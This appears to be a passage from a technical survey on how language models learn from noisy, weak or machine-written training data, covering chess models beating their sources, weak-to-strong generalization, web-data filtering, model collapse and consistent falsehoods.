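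A model can outperform its source even when it learns from only one. If someone usually gives the right answer but sometimes picks one at random, the right answer is still the most common, and a model that always chooses it makes no mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also proved a result for sources that specialize in different topics. For example, suppose ten sources each know one of ten topics perfectly and guess among four options on the rest. Each scores 32.5%. On any topic, the specialist gives the right answer and, on average, a quarter of the others guess it, so the right answer gets an average of 32.5% of the votes, against 22.5% for each wrong answer. With enough data, a model that always gives the most common answer scores 100%.

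### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested this with human games from the chess server Lichess. They trained small neural networks, each with 50 million weights, to predict the next characters in the written record of a game. The models never saw a board, and nobody gave them the rules or marked which moves were good. They learned only from games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500, depending on the model.

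To rate the models, Zhang and colleagues had each one play 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. The first model was therefore rated about 500 points above the top of its training range, and on common rating scales a player with that lead over an opponent can expect to score about 95% of the points. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

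Lowering the temperature helped most in a few positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, no single blunder is the most common move. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each possible move in 100 games by the lowest-rated model. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average estimate from 37.8% to about 40%, but in some positions it rose by more than five percentage points. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

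Most positions after about move 16 occur only once in the data, so the data doesn't show what most players would do in them. The model has to treat similar positions alike, just as mistakes about neighbouring numbers all give evidence about the same boundary.

Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that the model trained on the strongest players failed to surpass them because those players' games were not diverse enough. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes additional random mistakes, in which case a vote removes the mistakes. But the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000 may not be random mistakes, because players rated 1500 may share the same gaps in their understanding. To check the hypothesis, they measured how widely the players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times. The moves varied most in the data with the cutoff at 1000 and least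 with the cutoff at 1500.

This fits the hypothesis but is weak evidence for it, because there were only three datasets and the measure leaves out most of the middle of the game. A small network that has to follow the game from text may also have a limit near 1500, where the other two models ended up. Variety alone is not enough either, since sources can disagree a lot and still mostly be wrong in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues add that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

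### Sources who know different things

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this removal of errors skill denoising and distinguishes it from two other ways a model can outperform its sources. In skill selection, the model answers each question the way people who know the subject do. In skill generalisation, it combines what different people know to answer questions that none of them could.

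To test all three, they built a network of facts structured like the database Wikidata but with invented names, so that the facts could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data. Simulated sources then wrote paragraphs based on what each believed. In the denoising experiment, every source had a fixed chance of knowing each fact. Otherwise it believed a false version, in which a random person, place or other item of the same type replaced the right one.

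With 100 sources who were each right about only 20% of the facts, a model that always gave its most likely answer was right more than 80% of the time. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the sources, as Zhang and colleagues' theorem predicts. The right answer was usually the most common because about 20 of the 100 sources gave it, while the other 80 were scattered over many wrong answers. With only two options, as in Condorcet's jury, the majority of such sources would almost always be wrong.

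The size of this effect depends on how Abreu and colleagues generated the errors. They drew each source's errors independently and spread them evenly over the wrong answers. If 25 of the 80 mistaken sources had shared one false belief, that belief would usually have beaten the correct answer. The experiment therefore shows what a model can do when errors are independent, but it doesn't measure how often real errors are independent. Abreu and colleagues note that people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it, so they looked for a method that doesn't rely on a majority.

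Skill selection works if people write more about what they know. Take two sources, a and b, and let rₐ and r_b be the rewards their answers earn on a question, and gₐ and g_b the shares of the text about that question that each of them writes. Abreu and colleagues proved that a model that samples from the mixture can beat both sources only if

E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0,

where E is the average over the test questions. Much like a covariance, this average is positive when the source who writes more about a question also tends to be the one who answers it better.

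For example, suppose that half the questions are about law and half about cryptography. A lawyer is right 90% of the time about law and 50% about cryptography, and a cryptographer is the reverse, so each is right 70% of the time overall. If each writes 80% of the text about their own subject, the model is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of the time, which is 12 points better than either source, even at a temperature of 1. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that all sources contribute equally to every question. If the lawyer and the cryptographer each wrote half the text on both subjects, the model would be right 70% of the time. If each wrote 80% of the text about the other's subject, it would be right 58% of the time.

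In this example the expression equals 0.24, the sum of the model's two leads of 0.12 each. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the sum can also be positive when the model beats one source by a lot and falls slightly short of the other.

In the corresponding experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas of expertise. A model trained on sources who each knew only 1% or 10% of all facts reached nearly perfect accuracy, provided there were enough sources and they wrote mainly about what they knew. Real text meets the second condition only for some subjects. A model will answer questions about water like a hydrologist, as Cunningham points out, but questions about astrology like an astrologer. The people who write most about conspiracy theories may also be the least accurate about them.

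Cunningham distinguishes between a model that scores higher on average than any one person and a model that beats the best human answer to each question. A model can do well on average by reducing noise and combining the skills of different specialists. To beat the best answer to each question, it has to put together information from different people, find patterns they missed, or use knowledge that people apply but can't state.

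Abreu and colleagues tested whether a language model could combine facts from different sources. For example, one source might state who wrote a book and another where that writer was born, so answering where the book's author was born requires both. They trained a model with a billion weights on single facts and on 80,000 combined questions that one source could answer alone. On questions that required facts from different sources, the model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Its accuracy rose to 37% when the facts appeared in more varied wording, and to over 60% when it could write out the intermediate step. It had learned nearly all the single facts, so its failures came from combining them. The sources made no false statements, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can combine facts from sources that are often wrong.

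### Strong students of weak teachers

The models discussed so far had many sources to compare. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens when a capable model learns from one less capable teacher. The OpenAI researchers were interested in how people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, they used small language models to supervise larger ones from the GPT-4 family.

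They first trained a small model on correct answers to a task, and then used it to label new examples. A larger pretrained model, the student, was then trained on those labels, errors included. For comparison, Burns and colleagues trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (copy trained on correct answers − teacher).

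If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and a copy of the student trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of zero.

Students almost always outperformed their teachers, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% when teacher and student were similar in size, but almost nothing with the smallest teachers. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, they usually recovered about 10%.

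Burns and colleagues improved the results on the language tasks by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, later tested this technique alongside other methods, and only this one showed possible signs of a consistent benefit.

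The students had already learned a lot in pretraining, from text by people who could do many of these tasks well, and the weak labels mainly showed them which task to perform. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their results too optimistic for future systems whose abilities exceed anything in human text. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) asks how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70% accuracy, and looks for the explanation in their complementary knowledge. If their knowledge differs, the student can learn from the teacher and still be right in some cases where the teacher is wrong.

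### When the student copies the errors

Burns and colleagues expect that a student with unlimited training data would imitate its teacher perfectly and lose its whole advantage. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports a similar result in an experiment where large models learned to match the predictions of smaller ones. The students outperformed their teachers only when the amount of training text was limited. With more text, their error rose again until it equalled the teacher's. More data can therefore make a student worse when all the labels come from one flawed teacher.

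Burns and colleagues saw early signs of the same problem. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have added 15 percentage points to the share of the gap recovered, but finding that moment requires correct answers. Larger students still agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller models may be hard for pretrained models to fit when data is limited, and their initial tests indicated that students do better when the teacher's errors are hard to imitate.

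Theorists have since studied why students can outperform their teachers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations from earlier work: the student can represent more than the teacher, it has stronger or differently structured regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely), or its training stops before it has learned all the teacher's errors. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) proved for simple models that suitable regularisation in the student can compensate for too little in the teacher. They also showed that a student can learn the easy parts of a task from its teacher and rely on its own pretraining for hard parts that the teacher cannot capture.

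*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) relates the student's gain to how much its predictions differ from the teacher's. The analysis suggests that more decisive predictions can help, which fits the benefit of rewarding confidence and the effect of low-temperature sampling in chess.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows exactly how much a teacher's errors affect a student for linear models with squared-error loss. In the basic case, the student's error is the error it would have had with correct labels, plus the part of the teacher's error that the student can represent. In one of the paper's examples, the teacher's average error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Similarly, a student that can only draw a single boundary filters out a stray "no" for 63, but reproduces the whole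 mistake of a teacher who puts the boundary at 70.

A teacher's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its value for a particular student. Some errors are also especially harmful. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that confidently wrong labels can ruin a student's learning when the test cases differ from the training cases. It also notes that students with weak teachers still lag behind models trained on correct answers. In the theoretical model of *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the student's error cannot fall below a level that depends partly on the teacher's error.

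Li and Cai also show that unlabelled data alone cannot establish whether a student will outperform its teacher. They construct two situations in which the inputs, the teachers' answers and the trained students are identical, but the correct answers differ. In one, a student's error is 1 higher than its teacher's, and in the other it is 3 lower. Checking against trusted labels can settle the matter, and may not need many of them. The number of correct labels needed to choose how much weight to give each of several teachers depends on how many teachers there are and how much remains unknown about the differences between their students, but not on how complex the student's representation is.

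## Junk and machine-written text in pretraining

Much of the web text that language models train on consists of menus, product codes, garbled characters and spam, which, unlike a weak teacher's output, don't answer any question. A growing share of web text comes from other language models. Before pretraining, developers usually discard most of the text they collect. They care whether junk lowers the level a model can reach or only increases the training needed to reach it.

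### Networks that memorise wrong labels

The first clear evidence came from image classifiers in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), which replaced the true labels in a training set with random ones. Standard networks easily memorised the random labels but did no better than chance on new images. Networks this flexible lack the protection against occasional labelling errors that a classifier with a single adjustable boundary has.

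Neural networks can learn well from mostly wrong labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one in a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their network still recognised more than 90% of new digits. Random labels are spread evenly across the ten digits, so the correct label is still slightly more common than any other. Among 101 labels for images that look like a 7, about 11 are "7" and about 10 are each of the other digits.

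Networks can also learn other things while memorising errors. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022), networks trained on purely random labels still learned useful features of the images, as long as the training varied each image, for example by cropping it. Only the last layers fitted the random labels. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that have perfectly memorised the same random labels still give substantially different answers on new images.

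*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* tested a classifier on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Accuracy was 73.8% with correct labels and 74.8% with half the labels wrong. The paper attributes this small gain to the extra training in the noisy runs. On a ten-category subset, accuracy fell from 62% to 51%. The paper concludes that a large amount of correct data can outweigh the noise. But the larger collection also has more categories, which spreads the wrong labels more thinly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

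Image generators did much worse in the same study. When half the labels were wrong, 41% of the generated pictures matched the requested category, down from 94%. Imitating the training data explains most of this drop. If half the training pictures labelled "cat" show something else, a generator that samples from what it learned will draw something else about half the time. With 100 categories, though, the match rate fell from 65% to 17%, which is more than imitation would explain.

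### Training on unfiltered web pages

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Many developers get their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and keep only a small part of it. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether this is necessary when computation is plentiful. They drew a random pool of about 670 million tokens from a 240-trillion-token version of the archive and applied five filters to it:

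| Filter | What it keeps | Share of pool left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Documents without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Documents that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass all of these filters and similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb without duplicates, and only what a classifier rates as high quality | 2.1% |

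They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion weights on the whole pool and on each filtered version. Some runs repeated the same text many times. The main measure was the average loss on three collections of cleaner text, so predicting junk well did not improve a model's score.

The smallest model did better with any of the four looser filters than with the unfiltered pool, which showed no sign of catching up even after 100 billion tokens of training. But models with about 330 million weights or more did better on the unfiltered pool than on any of the five filtered versions, if they were trained long enough. The 1-billion-weight model trained on unfiltered text got the best result. Scores on question-answering tests were noisier but showed roughly the same pattern.

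The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which may have been too few for any model. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 100 million tokens that had passed the filter, and training on the unfiltered pool still gave better results.

They also deliberately added two kinds of junk: random strings made from 10,000 invented "words" of three to eight letters, and additional web documents with their words in random order. Both kinds hurt the smallest model, but the damage shrank as models grew. At 330 million weights, the models also trained on shuffled documents overtook the model trained on the pool alone after about 11 billion training tokens. The one exception was trained on eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text, and its loss was still falling when training ended.

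A shuffled document still shows which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris" when the words of "The capital of France is Paris" appear in random order. To benefit from this, a model has to recognise that the document is shuffled and keep what it learns about word order there separate from what it learns elsewhere. It cannot do this at the first word, because it has no earlier words to judge from, and the benefit disappeared at that position.

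Mohri and colleagues offer a simplified mathematical account of why size helps. In it, a model has to learn k tasks whose inputs never overlap, and it has room for r of them. If r is smaller than k, the model drops the tasks that contribute least to its performance, which may include useful ones. Once r reaches k, the model can learn the junk without dropping any other task.

### How much computation would no filter need?

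The larger the pool, the more passes a model trained on unfiltered text needs to overtake its counterpart trained on RefinedWeb. With 1 billion weights, the model needed about one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens, about three through 2 billion, and about ten through 10 billion. With 80 million weights, it never overtook its counterpart on the largest pool.

Mohri and colleagues extended these trends to all 240 trillion tokens in two ways, one assuming a fixed ratio of training tokens to weights and the other assuming four passes through the data. Both put the crossover at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is some 2,000 times the paper's best estimate for the largest pretraining runs, about 5 × 10²⁶, and ten times the 10²⁹ projected by 2030 in one forecast. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight and token, using 10³⁰ operations for four passes through the data would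 mean a model with about 170 trillion weights.

The calculation extrapolates a long way, since the full archive is 24,000 times as large as the largest pool in the experiments. It also compares unfiltered text only with RefinedWeb, not with the stricter filter. In some runs with very many passes, the loss began to rise again, so the two curves might never cross in that range. The experiments are good evidence that junk need not limit what a model can achieve, but they don't give developers a reason to stop filtering now.

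Mohri and colleagues make an exception for text that is false but looks like good text. They expect that a model will learn that the capital of France is Copenhagen if it reads this often enough. To see how common such text is, they had a language model judge web documents related to exam questions in four subjects. Documents that supported the right answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one in every subject. The check was brief and covered only topics that most writers get right.

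They also work out when a filter helps with a particular question. Suppose a model's answer reflects the relevant documents in its training data, and a fraction P of them give the right answer. If a filter keeps a fraction c of the right documents and a fraction w of the wrong ones, it lowers the loss on the right answer by

−ln(P + (1 − P) × w/c).

Filtering raises the share of documents that give the right answer only if it keeps a larger fraction of them than of the wrong ones. If a filter keeps half of the right documents and a quarter of the wrong ones, a collection that was 90% right becomes 95% right, and one that was 30% right becomes 46% right. A very strict filter can do harm by removing nearly all the documents that give the right answer.

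### Small budgets and unstable training

Filtering helps when a developer can train a model on only a small part of the available text. In *TBDFILTERING*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) grouped web documents by similarity and had a language model rate a sample from each group. They kept groups that were almost all good, discarded those that were almost all bad, and split mixed groups further. They then trained models with 270 million to 4 billion weights on 172 billion tokens, either from the best-rated documents or from a random sample. With the same amount of computation, filtering significantly improved the average result on eight standard tests.

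This is consistent with the results of Mohri and colleagues. One of the collections that Busa-Fekete and colleagues used has over 4 trillion tokens, so a training budget of 172 billion tokens covers about 4% of it, and every junk document takes the place of a better one. In the experiments of Mohri and colleagues, the budget was large enough to train on all the data many times, and the filtered datasets ran out of new text.

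Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained small models on datasets that contained up to 20% random tokens. At 20%, the loss on clean text rose by only about 1%. They argue that random sequences look nothing like ordinary text, so what a model learns about them hardly affects its predictions elsewhere.

However, noise that raises the loss less can reduce accuracy more. Ru and colleagues also tried noise drawn from a narrow range of tokens, which raised the loss less than evenly spread noise did. When they trained a simple linear classifier on the model's output, the narrow noise lowered average accuracy on four classification tasks from 71.2% to 69.8%, while accuracy with 20% evenly spread noise was 71.3%. The difference disappeared with a more flexible classifier, so the narrow noise probably made the information harder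 to extract without destroying it.

Noise within documents has a larger effect on the loss. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, a language model's loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59 when half of the tokens it had to predict in training were random. Because the loss is a logarithm, this means the model gave the right token about half as much probability as before. Even a perfect predictor would do nearly the same, because when half of the training tokens are random, the best prediction leaves half of the probability for random tokens. This alone raises the loss by ln 2, or 0.69. Only 0.03 of the increase is left to explain, so the model had apparently learned almost everything it would have learned from clean text.

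At high noise levels, though, training that model failed until the researchers averaged over more examples at each step, up to twelve times as many as usual. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) examined such failures in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, using models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters (weights). They inserted random tokens into clean documents and repeated each experiment 20 times, counting a run as a failure if its loss rose well above its earlier minimum and stayed there. None of the runs on clean text failed.

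When the training data contained noise, failures became more common as the models grew, particularly as they gained layers. A 35-layer model with 2.5 billion weights failed in 15% of runs when 5% of the tokens were noise. Noise drawn at random from only five tokens did more damage than noise drawn from the whole vocabulary, and inserting noise between words did more damage than overwriting them.

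Larger models handle junk better in one set of experiments and worse in the other. The two sets used different noise. Zhang and colleagues mixed it into the sentences and deliberately used the most disruptive kind they had found, while Mohri and colleagues added it as separate documents. The failures also have a known fix. They occur when attention scores, which set how much weight the model gives each earlier token, become too large. QK-layernorm limits these scores, and it prevented every failure, even with 70% noise, where all runs had failed without it. Clean text still gave the lowest loss. All runs had the same number of training steps, so runs with noise trained on less clean text.

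### Junk and the memory for facts

Overall loss can hide the effect on rare facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many facts a model can store, using invented biographies with details such as birthdays and employers. The model stored about 2 bits of information per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, in varied wording, and about 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times (one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question).

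They then added junk until it made up seven eighths of the training text. The junk was drawn from biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared in training. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the model stored up to 20 times less useful information than before. More repetition made up for part of the loss. With 1,000 repetitions of each useful fact, the model stored about 0.8 bits per weight with junk, compared with 2 bits without it.

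The junk biographies probably did their damage by disrupting the learning of the useful ones, which looked exactly the same. They can't have filled the model with useless facts, because it learned almost nothing from them. Two other results support this explanation. Junk about only 1,000 people, repeated many times, did no harm. And when Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker at the start of every useful biography, the loss of capacity shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and it vanished once each fact had appeared 300 times in training.

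The model learned to prioritise the text after the marker without being given the marker's meaning. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore suggest adding the name of the source website, such as wikipedia.org, to every document in a training corpus. The most plausible reason random strings do so little harm is that a model can recognise them even without a label.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed a small set of fact-rich biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, models memorised almost none of them, even with much longer training. Above that share, the models quickly memorised many more. The critical share was lower for larger models. A model of limited size reduces its loss most by using its weights for the text it sees most often, so it may not learn rare facts unless it has weights left over. Junk can therefore limit how many rare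 facts a model of a given size learns, but a larger model or a better mixture can remove that limit.

### Deleting a subject

Removing good text has a different effect from adding bad text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested whether developers could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data, with medical content as a stand-in. They used a classifier to find and remove medical passages from a corpus of educational web pages, then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on the rest.

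After further training on multiple-choice questions, the largest models scored close to chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable decline in biology, other sciences or the humanities. With individual medical tokens removed from the training data, the largest model needed more than 7,000 times as much computation to predict medical text as well as a model trained on everything. Removing whole documents instead increased the computation needed by a factor of only about 30. Documents about other subjects also contain medical remarks, and models evidently learn from them.

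The gap between models trained with and without the medical text widened as the models grew, while the harm from junk in Mohri and colleagues' experiments shrank. A larger model can learn to ignore junk, but it can't learn from text that has been removed. A filter that removes useful material along with the junk can therefore lower the best performance a model can reach.

Toxic text can be useful in pretraining. Earlier studies cited by Rathi and Radford found that models trained on less of it were harder to teach to respond properly to toxic requests. In Rathi and Radford's own experiments with medicine, however, the filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did.

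### Training on the output of other models

Text written by language models is usually fluent, and much of it is accurate. But models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models can lose information even when none of them makes a mistake. Researchers call this model collapse.

Suppose a corpus has 100 documents. Fifty state the same well-known fact, and each of the other fifty states a different rare one. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new documents, each a random draw from what it learned. Each later model trains only on the previous model's 100 documents. Any given rare fact has a 1% chance of appearing in each of the first model's documents, so the chance that it appears in none of them, and is lost to every later model, is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

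On average, about 32 of the fifty rare facts survive the first round, 14 survive five rounds and 8 survive ten, even though every sentence in the corpus is still true. The well-known fact is almost certain to survive all ten. After ten rounds, rare facts still take up about half the corpus on average, so measuring their share would reveal little of the loss, but each surviving rare fact fills about six documents.

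Low temperatures speed this up. At a temperature of 0.5, the well-known fact goes from being 50 times as likely as each rare one to 2,500 times as likely, and it fills about 98% of the first new corpus. Low temperatures helped the chess models by making rare blunders less likely, but they also make rare facts less likely.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, demonstrated model collapse with a small language model and text from Wikipedia. Each generation trained on text that the previous one had written. The models got worse at predicting real text, but much less so when a tenth of the original data stayed in the mixture. Given a prompt about medieval church architecture, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. They attribute collapse to the chance loss of rare cases, models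 that cannot represent the data exactly, and training that doesn't find the best fit. Rare cases disappear in the early stage, and by the late stage the output has little resemblance to the original data.

These experiments replaced most or all of the old text in every round, but old text generally stays on the web when a new model comes out. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing old data with accumulating it, so that each model trains on the original data and everything earlier models generated. They trained language models on short children's stories, and also tested generators of images and molecular structures. The loss on real data grew from one generation to the next when new data replaced the old, but not when the data accumulated.

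They also proved a version of this for linear regression. If each generation replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of error, so after n rounds the error is n times what it was after the first. If the data accumulate, the k-th batch makes up only one part in k of the total. Its random errors then shift the result by 1/k as much, and because the measure of error is a square, they contribute 1/k² as much. The total is at most

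1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

times the error of the first round. This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds follow.

When data accumulate, each model has to read more text than the one before. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, let the data accumulate but trained every generation on a sample of the same size. Performance then declined, though slowly. Even when the error stays limited, more data may not keep reducing it. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, proved for regression models that even a very small fixed share of generated data can stop a growing dataset from improving the result. The generated data carry the earlier model's systematic errors, which more data of the same kind cannot remove.

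Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found eight definitions in the research literature, ranging from the loss of rare cases to total failure. They consider the worst outcomes unlikely, because those arise under conditions that don't match how developers build datasets. But a model can still lose rare facts long before it visibly fails, as in the example of the 100 documents.

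Developers now also generate training text on purpose. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports tests with over 1,000 models. Large training runs reached the same loss five to ten times as fast when a third of the training text was web pages reworded by a language model and the rest was ordinary web text. Models trained only on generated textbooks did notably worse on many kinds of text. Those textbooks contain only what the model that wrote them could recall, without the human author's knowledge that a reworded page keeps. The tests covered a single round of generation, so they don't show the effect of repeated rounds. Mohri and colleagues' work doesn't settle the effect of machine-written web pages either, because their pool dates from before 2023 and probably contains few of them.

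Checking generated text before training on it can add information that the model lacked. Suppose a model's answers are right 70% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 91% are right, so the next model trains on better data than the first could produce alone. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, tested this on a problem in matrix algebra and on news summaries. Training on unchecked output made later models worse, but selecting output with an imperfect checker prevented this.

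However, the checker's errors limit how much checking can help. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses repeated rounds of generating, checking and retraining in linear regression. The results improve at first, but over many rounds they move towards what the checker treats as correct, so the gains stop and may reverse unless the checker is perfectly reliable. A checker can also reject a false statement about a rare fact, but it cannot restore the fact if no document states it any more.

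## Consistent falsehoods in training text

Random strings and shuffled documents do little lasting harm, probably because a model can tell them apart from ordinary text. A false statement in good prose looks like ordinary text, and if many documents repeat it, their agreement can look like confirmation. Mohri and colleagues expect models to learn falsehoods of this kind, but they did not test this, because they added only junk to their training data.

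### A right and a wrong solution to every problem

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether a model favours true statements over false ones that are equally common. The training text contained 5,000 problems in multi-step arithmetic, factoring, solving equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on this text alone.

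The wrong solutions came in two versions. In the first, each contained a random mistake. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15, but a wrong solution might say 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In the second, all wrong solutions to problems of one type followed the same false rule. If that rule were a(b + c) = ab + c, the wrong answer to this problem would be 2x + 5.

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in the text would give the correct solution half the probability. To find out whether a model did better, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have written for a problem (12 on average for random mistakes) and calculated

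share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …].

The last column of this table gives the more usual measure, which is how often the correct solution beats a single wrong one:

| Weights in the model | Share, random mistakes | Share, one false rule | Pairs won, random mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 71.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 84.1% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 89.2% |
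| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 87.4% |

When the incorrect solutions contained random mistakes, the largest of these models gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, nine points above the 50% expected from frequency alone. When the incorrect solutions followed one false rule, the correct solution had no advantage at any model size. The false rule's solutions were slightly shorter on average, and language models tend to give shorter strings more probability, so the figures just below 50% don't mean that the models favoured the false rule. Among solutions of equal length, the correct solution's share was 46.7% to 49.3%.

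Weak arithmetic partly explains why the correct solution's share against random mistakes was low in the small models. In a related test, a model with 3.5 million weights, trained only on correct solutions, still assigned about a third of the probability to wrong ones. With 86 million weights, the figure was 0.3%. Krestnikov also tested models with 418 million to 3 billion weights on unseen problems. The correct solution's share was between 54% and 57% against random mistakes and within a percentage point of 50% against a false rule.

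Krestnikov started from the link between prediction and compression. One rule covers all the correct solutions to a type of problem, so a model can learn it once and use it thousands of times, but it has to memorise random mistakes one by one. The false rule a(b + c) = ab + c is as short and easy to apply as the correct one, so ignoring it doesn't help a model compress the training text.

The models trained with false rules had evidently learned the correct ones too. The models with 86 million weights were tested by having them write their own solutions, always choosing the most likely next character. On three of the four types of problem, those trained with random mistakes got about 70% right and those trained with false rules about 47%, so the second group evidently used the correct and false methods about equally often. Neither group solved any problems of the fourth type, multi-step arithmetic.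 Nothing in the training text showed which method was right, so this is an identifiability problem, and a few verified answers would be enough to solve it.

Models favor a false rule when it is more common than the true one. The smallest models preferred the false rule to the correct one in 72% of comparisons when it accounted for 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when it accounted for 80%. Random mistakes have a much weaker effect. With four random mistakes for every correct solution, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct one 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% it would have given by copying frequencies.

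### Why comparing two answers exaggerates

Studies of contradictory training data usually compare the correct answer with one wrong answer. Suppose half of the solutions in the training data are correct and the rest each contain one of ten equally common mistakes. A model that only reproduces these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%. The correct solution is then more probable than the wrong one in every comparison, with 91% of their combined probability.

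In the largest model of Krestnikov's first series, the correct solution received 77.6% of the probability when compared with the one mistake that the training text contained, and it was the more probable of the two in 87.4% of such pairs. Measured from 50%, these figures overstate the real preference of nine points by factors of about three and four, respectively. Still, dividing wrong answers among many forms does help a model that always gives its most likely answer, as it helped the chess models.

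This flaw undid the main argument in the first version of Krestnikov's paper, that models favour the truth more strongly when the false alternative takes longer to describe. In the central experiment, the wrong solution to each problem followed a rule chosen at random from a set of one to ten false rules. The correct solution won 47% of pairs with one rule, 79% with two and 90% with ten, but its share of the total probability was 47.9%, 47.8% and 38.7% respectively. It won more pairs only because the additional rules split the wrong probability among more solutions.

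Krestnikov withdrew that claim and two others. One was that models give a consistent false rule more probability than the truth because the false rule is simpler. The higher probability turned out to come from shorter solutions. The other was that models of every size prefer correct answers.

### Errors that a model can predict

In a further experiment, Krestnikov kept the list of possible wrong answers the same, at about 17 or 18 per problem, and changed how one was chosen for the training text. When the choice was random, models with 418 million weights or more assigned about 55% of the probability to the correct solution. When the choice depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, a pattern these models can learn, the share fell to about 44%. When it depended on all the numbers at once, the models never learned the pattern, and the share stayed close to the level for random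 choice.

Whether an error counts as random noise therefore depends partly on the learner. If a pattern of errors is too complicated for a model to learn, the errors affect it much as random ones would, while a more capable model might learn the pattern and reproduce them. In the experiment, the correct solution still had nearly twice the probability of the particular wrong one used in the text, so the result doesn't show that models adopt a predictable falsehood over the truth. Krestnikov could not determine whether the lower share came from a pull towards the errors or from less confidence in the right answer.

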